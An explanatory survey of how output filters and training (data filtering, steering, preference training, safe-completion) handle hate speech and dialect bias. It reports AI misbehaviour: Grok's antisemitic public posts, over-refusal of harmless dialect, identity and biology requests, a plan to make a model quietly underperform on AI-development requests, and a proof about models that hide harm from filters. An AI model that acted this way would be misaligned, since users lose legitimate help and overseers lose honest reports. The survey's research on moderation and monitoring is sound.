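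Developers still use word lists, as Stranisci and colleagues' audit of pretraining filters illustrates, but many also use classifiers. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective at different thresholds. They then measured how well the models answered questions on subjects unrelated to toxicity.

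| Perspective threshold | Share of data kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |

Having less training data may explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it. When the team instead filtered C4 for text quality and kept 73% of it, the average score rose by 1.2.

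Models trained on heavily filtered data wrote less toxic text, but they were also worse at recognising toxicity, even after further training for that task. The test sets included ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which both focus on implicit hate. A guard model built from a model trained on filtered data may therefore miss more coded hate. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained with the opposite filter, which removed the documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

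Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the data and to score what the models wrote, which is the circular evaluation that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. Longpre's main tests also do not separate results by dialect or identity group. Welbl and colleagues did separate them, and their filtered models' performance fell more on AAE and on text about some groups.

### Keeping toxic text and steering the model later

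If a model has to be trained on toxic text to recognise it, a developer could leave that text in the training data and suppress toxic output later. Li, Chen and colleagues tried this with models of about one billion parameters in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025). They trained each model on the same amount of C4 and varied how much text they added from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the data.

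The team then used steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it generates text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to find the parts of the model whose activity best separated toxic from harmless sentences, then shifted the activity of 30 of those parts away from toxicity. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores for the output, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model's loss on ordinary web text.

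| Training data and method | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Adding 4chan text to the training data made the model more toxic before steering but easier to steer away from toxicity. Li and colleagues attribute this to a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which steering can suppress without disturbing much else. The probes were indeed more accurate in the model trained on 4chan text. Strong steering still increased the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which raises perplexity by more than 80%. When more than 10% of the data came from 4chan, the steered models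 became more toxic again.

The benefit also appeared with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. After DPO, the toxicity score on ToxiGen prompts was 38.9 for the model trained on clean data and 27.5 for the model whose training data was 10% 4chan. Fine-tuning on example responses reduced the gap to less than two points.

Perspective's scores are a weak basis for these conclusions. Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen, so a steered model that expressed the same contempt more politely could appear to have improved. The experiment also provides little evidence about over-blocking. Adding abuse from 4chan does not restore the harmless AAE and identity mentions that a filter has wrongly removed, and the main tests did not cover dialect.

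### Removing single tokens

Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text because of a few words. A long interview in AAE, for example, might be removed because of one reclaimed slur. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. A classifier labels every token in the training data. In one version, the model can read the unwanted tokens but does not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model does not read them either.

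Rathi and Radford tested this on medicine, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, rather than on hate speech. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related subjects such as biology. Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering and did less damage to biology knowledge. With tokens hidden, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

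The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions. After this training, it declined about twice as many new ones as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. This seems to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering weakens a model's ability to recognise toxicity. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a model can recognise a medical question by words it has hardly seen. It cannot recognise toxic text this way, because toxic text consists largely of words that the model has also seen in harmless text.

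The same point limits how much the method could help with hate speech. In "Funny how this street was safe until *they* moved in", no single token is hateful, and a filter that removed "they" or "safe" would damage a lot of ordinary text. The filtered models also had trouble telling one medical field from another. A model trained without hateful tokens might have similar trouble telling an attack on a group from a rebuttal of that attack, although nobody has tested this directly.

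Rathi and Radford show that an inaccurate classifier can still filter training data effectively if the developer lowers its threshold and trains a large enough model on the remaining data. For hate speech, lowering the threshold would remove even more of the dialect text and identity mentions that classifiers wrongly flag.

### How preference training magnifies a small difference

Preference training, which includes RLHF, acts after pretraining and moves the language model towards responses that earn high rewards. To keep it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then tries to maximise:

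average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

KL is the divergence between the two models' distributions, and β sets how strong the penalty is. If p(x) is the original probability of response x to a given prompt, and r(x) is its reward, the best possible model gives x the probability:

π(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of p(x) × exp(r(x) ÷ β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to get r(x) = β ln(π(x) ÷ p(x)) + β ln Z. Putting this into the quantity to maximise gives, for any model q:

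β ln Z − β × KL(q ‖ π)

The first term is the same for every q. The divergence in the second term is zero when q equals π and positive otherwise, so no model does better than π.

Z cancels out when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so training multiplies their relative odds by exp(difference in reward ÷ β). Suppose a reward model scores a response in a dialect 0.5 lower than an equally good response in standard English. The dialect's relative odds then fall to exp(−1), or 0.37 times their original value, if β is 0.5, and to exp(−5), or 0.007 times, if β is 0.1. The table shows how the dialect's share of responses changes from two starting points.

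| Dialect's share before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (one response in eleven) | 3.5% | 0.07% |
| 95% (the user asked for the dialect) | 87% | 11% |

With the weaker penalty, the model would mostly ignore a direct request for the dialect. These numbers are based on the assumptions that training reaches the optimum, which it only approximates in practice, and that the difference in reward stays the same when the user asks for the dialect.

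A hard output filter is a limiting case of the same formula. If every text that passes the filter gets a reward of 0 and every flagged text gets −c, training multiplies the odds of a flagged text by exp(−c ÷ β), which approaches zero as c grows. In the limit, the trained model has the same output distribution as an app that retries until a response passes, including all of the filter's false positives and false negatives.

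Most reward models give graded scores, which can cause harm that a threshold would not. A harmless response that scores slightly low would pass a filter, but preference training makes the model less likely to produce it. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring responses, much as in best-of-K selection with a very large K.

### What reward models prefer

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined whether real reward models score AAE lower. The team tested 17 open models that did well on RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts with one better and one worse response. Some were DPO models, for which the team used the formula above in reverse. The more a model had raised a response's probability compared with its original version, the higher the implied reward.

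After removing programming questions, Mire and colleagues had 1,843 prompts with paired responses. They translated all of them into African American English (AAE) using two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. They then tested whether the models still gave the better response a higher score. All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE versions, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

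Biased rewards can make a model both less safe and less helpful for AAE speakers. For a request in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model gave the higher score to a refusal, but for "What my partner iPhone PIN?" it gave the higher score to a response that supplied a number. For a question about putting a sick dog to sleep, another reward model scored a supportive answer higher in standard English but a flat refusal higher in AAE.

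All 17 models also gave higher scores to responses in standard English than to the same responses in AAE. This held even when the prompt was in AAE, so training with these rewards would teach a chatbot to answer AAE in standard English.

The results were much less clear for text written by people. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs, mostly AAE tweets with human translations into standard English. Six models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the AAE version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Tweets are unlike the responses that reward models normally judge, and the team had to score them without a prompt. But the rule-based translations also have a weakness. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated text from the spelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised odd text as well as the dialect.

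The study measures differences in standard deviations, so its results can't be put directly into the formula to predict how much AAE a trained chatbot would lose. A reply in standard English is also not always harmful. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. But a novelist who asks for dialogue in AAE does need it, and the same reward model would affect both kinds of users.

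### Prejudice that human feedback leaves in place

Annotators who compare responses can penalise open racism, but they are less likely to notice when a model associates a dialect with worse traits. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics. The study gave language models a tweet in AAE, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", or its equivalent in standard English, in prompts that never mentioned race. It then measured the probability the models assigned to different adjectives as descriptions of the writer.

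To see what human feedback changes, the researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. The table gives the average favourability of the five adjectives most strongly associated with each prompt, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans openly | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Shows text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

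GPT-3.5 described African Americans as "brilliant" and "passionate" when the prompt named them, but it associated speakers of African American English (AAE) with "lazy", "aggressive" and "dirty". The change in associations with AAE speakers from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 was not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback taught the model to hide its prejudice. A more cautious reading is that feedback reduced the prejudice annotators could see and had no clear effect on the rest. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may also differ in ways other than human feedback.

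The experiment shows an error in training that resembles a filter's failure to catch coded hate. In both cases, prejudice remains because the people or programs judging the text respond mainly to what is explicit. The experiment measures associations, so it does not show that GPT-3.5 wrote hateful text.

Later studies broadly confirm that models hold dialect against people, although they differ on open attitudes:

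- *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same technique and found unfavourable associations with African Americans in every model, even when the prompt named the group. Human feedback evidently does not always produce the polite surface that Hofmann and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5.
- *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets with the same meaning, either separately or in pairs, and reports greater bias with pairs. This could matter for preference training, where the judges, which are sometimes language models, also compare two responses at a time.
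- Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models*, tested ten models on judgements about housing. All ten associated AAE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin fared worst overall.

The 2026 results make it unlikely that the problem was limited to older models, but they do not isolate the effect of human feedback. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) addresses a related problem, the persistence of harms that exclude transgender and non-binary people in models after alignment training.

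### Refusals that depend on the group

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually through example refusals and preference training. If the examples contain more attacks on some groups than on others, the model may learn to treat a group's name as part of what makes a request harmful. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for such differences with 800 harmful requests, each repeated for 41 groups with only the group's name changed. One request was for an essay on why members of a group should not have important jobs in technology firms. The researchers gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

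All three models refused more often for some groups than for others:

| Attribute | More often refused | Less often refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Religion | Jewish, Muslim | Taoist, atheist, Christian |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |

GPT-4o was the only model that showed no significant difference by gender. For sexual orientation, every model was most willing to write the harmful text about heterosexual people. Adding "transgender" to a nationality or religion that the models rarely protected often raised the refusal rate considerably.

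Every request was harmful, so refusing was the right response and these differences are not over-blocking. The models erred by answering, and their answers more often attacked groups such as Americans and men. Still, the study isolates the effect of a group's name, and a model that becomes more cautious when it reads "Jewish" or "transgender" could also refuse harmless requests about those groups more often, though Khorramrouz and Levy did not test this. *Dialect vs Demographics* offers some support for the concern, since the chat model it tested partly declined far more prompts when users said they were Black.

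The study is also one of the few to test whether a filter or the model caused the refusals. The researchers ran Gemini once with Google's adjustable filters off and once with them set to block text highly likely to be unsafe. The mix of refusals and answers did not change significantly, so the refusals came mostly from the model or from protections that the setting does not control.

The rankings of refusals are more reliable than the figures for compliance. The researchers found most refusals by searching for standard phrases, and had each model classify its own remaining responses. In a sample of 500, the labels for full refusals matched human annotators' labels almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.98, but F1 was between 0.52 and 0.58 for full compliance and for answers with a disclaimer.

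### Training a model to reason about a policy

A model trained only to answer or refuse can do little to adapt its response to context. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes another approach. The model first learns from examples that reason about the text of a safety policy. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpful responses and penalises unsafe ones in proportion to how severe the harm would be. The model can earn a reward for giving the safe part of an answer or suggesting a safer alternative, which reduces the incentive to refuse outright.

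A model trained to refuse might decline a playwright's request for a speech by a racist politician because of how the request sounds. With safe-completion training, it could write a scene that makes the character's prejudice clear without producing a speech that a real campaign could use. The judgement then depends more on the response and less on the user's apparent intent, so merely mentioning a group in the request should matter less.

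The response still needs a judge, however, and that judge can make the same mistakes as an output filter. If it treats a reclaimed slur as mild hate, the penalty will be small but can still make the response much less likely. Under the reward formula, with β at 0.1, lowering the reward by 0.1 cuts a response's relative odds to 37% of their original value. A written exception for reclaimed slurs would help only if the judge applied it correctly, and Zhang and colleagues found that even GPT-5.5 often misapplied exceptions.

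OpenAI reports that GPT-5, which it trained in this way, was safer than its earlier model o3 on dual-use requests, whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. It also found that GPT-5's failures were less severe and that the model was substantially more helpful. These findings do not show whether the training reduced errors on dialect or identity mentions, or made the model less likely to write coded hate. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused to repeat an encyclopaedia article on ethnic stereotypes, which suggests that at least some over-blocking remained.

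A developer could check whether the training reduced over-blocking by testing the model before and after training on pairs of harmless requests that differ only in dialect or in the group they name. For coded hate, people who know the codes would have to read the responses, because an automatic grader might miss the same terms that the training missed.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to explain themselves and offer safer alternatives instead of just refusing. Its own method, which steers the model as it writes, changes how the model words a refusal but not which requests it refuses. If the model wrongly refuses a harmless request for a story that mentions a Muslim family, the user would get a fuller explanation but still wouldn't get the story.

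## Output filtering and training compared as ways to align a model

Training often reproduces the mistakes of the classifiers it relies on. Training and output filtering therefore differ more in how a developer can respond to an error than in the errors themselves.

| | Output filter | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Time to change | Minutes for a threshold, weeks for a retrained classifier | A new round of training and testing |
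| Visibility of errors | The developer can record each block and the text behind it | Text the model never writes leaves no record |
| Context | Whatever the developer passes to the classifier | The whole conversation |
| Running cost | Added to every response | Mostly paid once |
| Knowledge of hate | Unchanged | At risk, especially if the developer filters training data |
| Downloaded weights | Absent unless the user adds it | Included, though further training can weaken it |

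Only small changes to a filter are quick. A classifier that has learned the wrong boundary needs new training data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work on one filter for Claude Fable 5, which the company had released in June. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts, and then retrained and tested the filter.

Users see a filter's errors only if the developer reports them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, software can recognise a refusal by one of Fable 5's classifiers and retry the request on another model. But Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less effective at requests about developing frontier AI without telling the user. Willison (2026) records that the company apologised after an outcry and made this safeguard visible. A reviewer can read a record of blocked text, even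 if the user has no way to appeal the block, but there is no such record when a chatbot has learned to avoid African American English (AAE).

A filter that processes only a model's reply can't identify what "There is some truth in that" agrees with. Giving the filter more context, such as the user's prompt, costs money. When Anthropic replaced separate checks on prompts and responses with one classifier that processes both together, computing costs rose by 50%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

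An output filter leaves the model able to explain a slur or judge someone else's post. Safety training can interfere with these abilities even if the model has read plenty of hateful text. In *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on over 90% of items in most tests, and the paper leaves it out of the main analysis. The paper attributes such failures to strong safety training, but most were empty replies, which could also have a technical cause.

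Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without a filter, so a developer of an open model cannot rely on filtering alone. For a hosted model, keeping the filter separate from the model is useful because the developer can lift it for selected users. Anthropic, for example, gave a small group of cyberdefenders access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

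### When a second check helps

A separate filter is easy to test because it takes a text and returns a score, which allowed Hartmann and colleagues to send millions of texts to five moderation services. To test a trained model, an auditor first has to get it to write something, and other prompts might still produce worse text. A filter can also catch hateful text that training failed to prevent.

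But filtering adds little to training if it misses the same texts. Suppose training removes 90% of the open hate and 30% of the coded hate from the earlier invented example of 10,000 outputs, of which 60 were openly hateful and 40 contained coded hate. That leaves 6 openly hateful texts and 28 with coded hate. A filter with the same error rates, but with errors independent of those in training, would let through about 20 of the remaining 34. If the developer had used the filter's classifier to decide what to train away, the filter could let through all 34, because the classifier scores those texts too low. Using another company's classifier may not solve this, because all five services in Hartmann and colleagues' audit were worse at detecting implicit hate.

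A filter with the same blind spots as the training can still catch failures unrelated to training, such as a faulty update to the model's instructions.

### What filtering leaves in the model

The main objection to filtering is that it hides a model's behaviour without changing it. A model that often writes hateful text will keep writing it, and users will see whatever the filter misses.

Preference training doesn't remove the behaviour completely either. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that common training methods make harmful responses less likely but still possible. The reward formula for preference training has this property because it multiplies each response's probability by a positive number. If a hateful response earns a reward 5 lower than an acceptable one, and β is 0.5, its odds relative to the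 acceptable one are multiplied by exp(−10), or about 1/22,000. A hard filter reduces the probability to zero, but only for text it recognises.

Dutt and colleagues also tested filters on several current models using adversarial prompts. The rate of harmful output fell as the filters made more queries, then levelled off above zero. But the researchers identified harm by keywords, so their count could include harmless text and miss harmful text without those words.

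Making a model less likely to write hateful text is still worthwhile, because the developer can then raise the filter's threshold and block harmless text less often.

Another objection is that filters are often less capable than the models they check. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, note that most guard models are much smaller than the main model, partly because large ones would be slow and expensive. A filter can reduce this disadvantage by using the main model's own computations. Anthropic's newer system starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. The probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already done most of it. Anthropic built the system to detect information about weapons, so it doesn't show whether a probe could tell a reclaimed slur from an attack.

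### A proof about hidden harm

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, proved that no practical filter can catch every kind of harmful output. It shows that for any language model there can be a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. A related result about filtering prompts applies only to filters that run much faster than the model.

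Both results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle encrypts a message quickly, but decrypting it requires a long computation with no shortcut. Cryptographers have proposed several, based on problems they believe to be hard.

According to the theorem, a model with undetectable harmful outputs can exist. The proof uses a hypothetical model that deliberately conceals harm, and the 2026 version states the limit as applying "in the worst case". The theorem doesn't estimate how often a typical chatbot's output would be undetectable or how often a filter will miss ordinary hate speech.

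Hate speech also has to be understood to insult or incite anyone. If a reader can recognise an attack in a few seconds, detecting it does not require a long computation. Ball and colleagues observe that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. Coded hate is harder to judge, but an outsider who misses a dogwhistle lacks knowledge that a glossary can supply. The theorem does not cover false positives on dialect and identity mentions.

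Ball and colleagues give an example closer to everyday discrimination, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of clients with certain characteristics. The plan might contain no hateful sentences, and a reader might need to know who the clients are to see the harm, so a hate-speech classifier would probably pass it. Training might not prevent it either, since the people or models grading responses could also miss the harm.

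### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before had brought back old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI concluded that they had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

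xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk's own comments suggest otherwise. On 12 July Musk described spending hours on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* reports. Both explanations could be partly right. xAI's experiments are evidence that the instructions triggered the posts, but a model trained on different data might have reacted to the same instructions less badly.

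xAI already had some checks in place, or had promised them. After Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, the company announced constant monitoring, controls on changes to the system prompt, and publication of the prompt, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. The July update nevertheless stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. By xAI's account, staff had noticed the problem that morning.

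It is unclear whether Grok's replies also went through a hate-speech filter. On the day of the posts, xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). xAI may have had no such filter before the announcement, or it may have had one that failed.

xAI deleted some of the posts and took Grok offline for a time, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist, antisemitic posts*. It then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. Before xAI had given its full explanation, the computer scientist Talia Ringer predicted that a proper fix would probably require retraining and called response filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids", in Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate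 posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*.

A filter would probably have stopped the worst posts, since hate-speech classifiers are best at recognising text like open praise of Hitler. A jump in the share of blocked replies would also have raised an alarm soon after the update, when most of xAI's staff were presumably asleep.

Other posts would have been harder to catch. Grok also repeated antisemitic memes and criticised Hollywood's "Jewish executives". A filter strict enough to block that remark might also have blocked Grok's summaries of news reports about it. If Grok had simply agreed with an extremist's post, a filter that read only the reply could have missed the problem. Filtering would have limited the damage while xAI looked for the cause, but the instructions would still have led Grok to echo the posts it was answering.

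### Why filters for weapons information refuse less

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which look for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have much lower reported error rates than hate-speech filters. An earlier prototype refused too many harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the improved version increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. It describes the increase in refusals, about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, as not statistically significant.

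The next version refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use and added about 1% to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that this version uses one fortieth as much computation as the classifier that reads every full exchange.

Part of the reason may be that the line between allowed and forbidden content is clearer for chemical weapons than for hate speech. Anthropic's rules can allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas, and chemists would agree on how to tell them apart. No comparable set of rules settles whether a slur is friendly, and members of the same community often disagree.

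However, the overall rate can be low even when the filter makes many errors close to the boundary. If one conversation in a hundred were about expert-level chemistry and the filter wrongly blocked a quarter of those, refusals across all traffic would rise by only 0.25 percentage points. Most people never ask such questions, whereas dialect and mentions of identity appear in conversations about anything. The low overall rate may therefore partly reflect how rarely users come near the subject.

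Fable 5 shows how unclear the boundary of another narrow harm can be. Anthropic deliberately launched it with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, because the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the over-blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. Anthropic later rewrote the rules, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its testing, so most of the requests diverted at launch had been harmless by its own later standard. By contrast, Anthropic's system card for the release reports very low rates of over-refusal by the model itself on prompts about the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

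Anthropic accepted these false positives because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. A single missed insult is rarely that harmful, so a similar rate of false positives is hard to justify for hate speech. Anthropic also plans to give researchers more access through a trusted programme. That remedy would not work for reclaimed slurs, because an app cannot reasonably ask users to prove that they are gay or Black before it writes their dialogue.

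### Critics of over-blocking and under-blocking

*"That Violates My Policies"* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025) assesses eight AI companies by the standards of international human rights law. The report, written for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, finds that the companies' hate-speech rules are generally vague and do not clearly define the aims that would justify them. None of the companies discloses its training data or its reinforcement learning process, where many decisions about acceptable speech take place. This lack of disclosure about training favours filters with published categories, because outsiders can read the rules and test whether the filter follows them.

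The researchers also gave each company's model 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Outright refusals had become rare, except from Alibaba's model, and most models were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post making the same case. xAI launched Grok 4 within days of the antisemitic posts, and it came first in the overall ranking with 65.2%. Openness raises a model's score and unrequested hateful replies don't affect it, so a model can rank high and still need a filter.

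Others stress the harm of letting hate speech through. Sabadin and colleagues argue that this harm falls on the same marginalised groups that over-flagging harms. Someone who faces abuse in a public discussion may leave it, so under-blocking can also reduce speech.

The weight each error deserves depends partly on where the text appears. A chatbot's private answer goes to the person who asked for it, whereas Grok's replies appeared in public, where the people they insulted could read them. A strict threshold is easier to defend for a bot that posts publicly than for a novelist's writing tool. For either product, a classifier that better separates hateful from harmless text would satisfy both sets of critics more than any choice of threshold.

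### Combining filters, models and people

One way to reduce both false positives and false negatives is to have a first classifier flag text readily and a more accurate one check what it flags. Anthropic's newer system does this. Its first stage can have more false positives because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

In the invented example, a threshold of 0.2 flags 990 harmless texts and 81 hateful ones. Suppose that a second judge reads these 1,071 texts and gets 90% of each kind right:

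| Design | Harmless texts blocked | Hateful texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, threshold 0.5 | 270 | 34 |
| One classifier, threshold 0.2 | 990 | 19 |
| Threshold 0.2, then a second judge | 99 | 27 |

The two-stage design makes fewer errors of both kinds than the single classifier at a threshold of 0.5, and the expensive second judge processes only about a tenth of the output. The gain depends on the second judge accurately classifying the cases that are difficult for the first. If it also misclassifies AAE as abuse, speakers of the dialect will benefit little.

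Passing a flagged request to a weaker model, as Fable 5 does, is less useful against hate speech than against pathogen design, because a weaker model is worse at designing pathogens but can still write insults about a religious group.

Developers can instead send a flagged response back to the model that wrote it. That model has the whole conversation, which may show that the slur belongs to a character in a novel. But the easiest way to lower the classifier's score is to remove whatever raised it, which could mean rewriting the character's speech in standard English or leaving out the word "Muslim". Developers therefore need to let the model justify its original text and have another judge settle the disagreement. No published study appears to have tested this design on dialect or reclaimed slurs.

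People are too slow to approve live responses, but they can review samples afterwards. Reviewers find over-blocking much more easily than missed hate. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, four out of five blocked texts are harmless, so a reviewer would find mistakes almost immediately. Only 34 of the 9,664 texts that pass are hateful, or about one in 284. Reviewers could find more of these by concentrating on texts that score just below the threshold, though they would still miss coded hate with very low scores. They would also need to know the dialects and codes involved, or they would repeat the annotators' mistakes.
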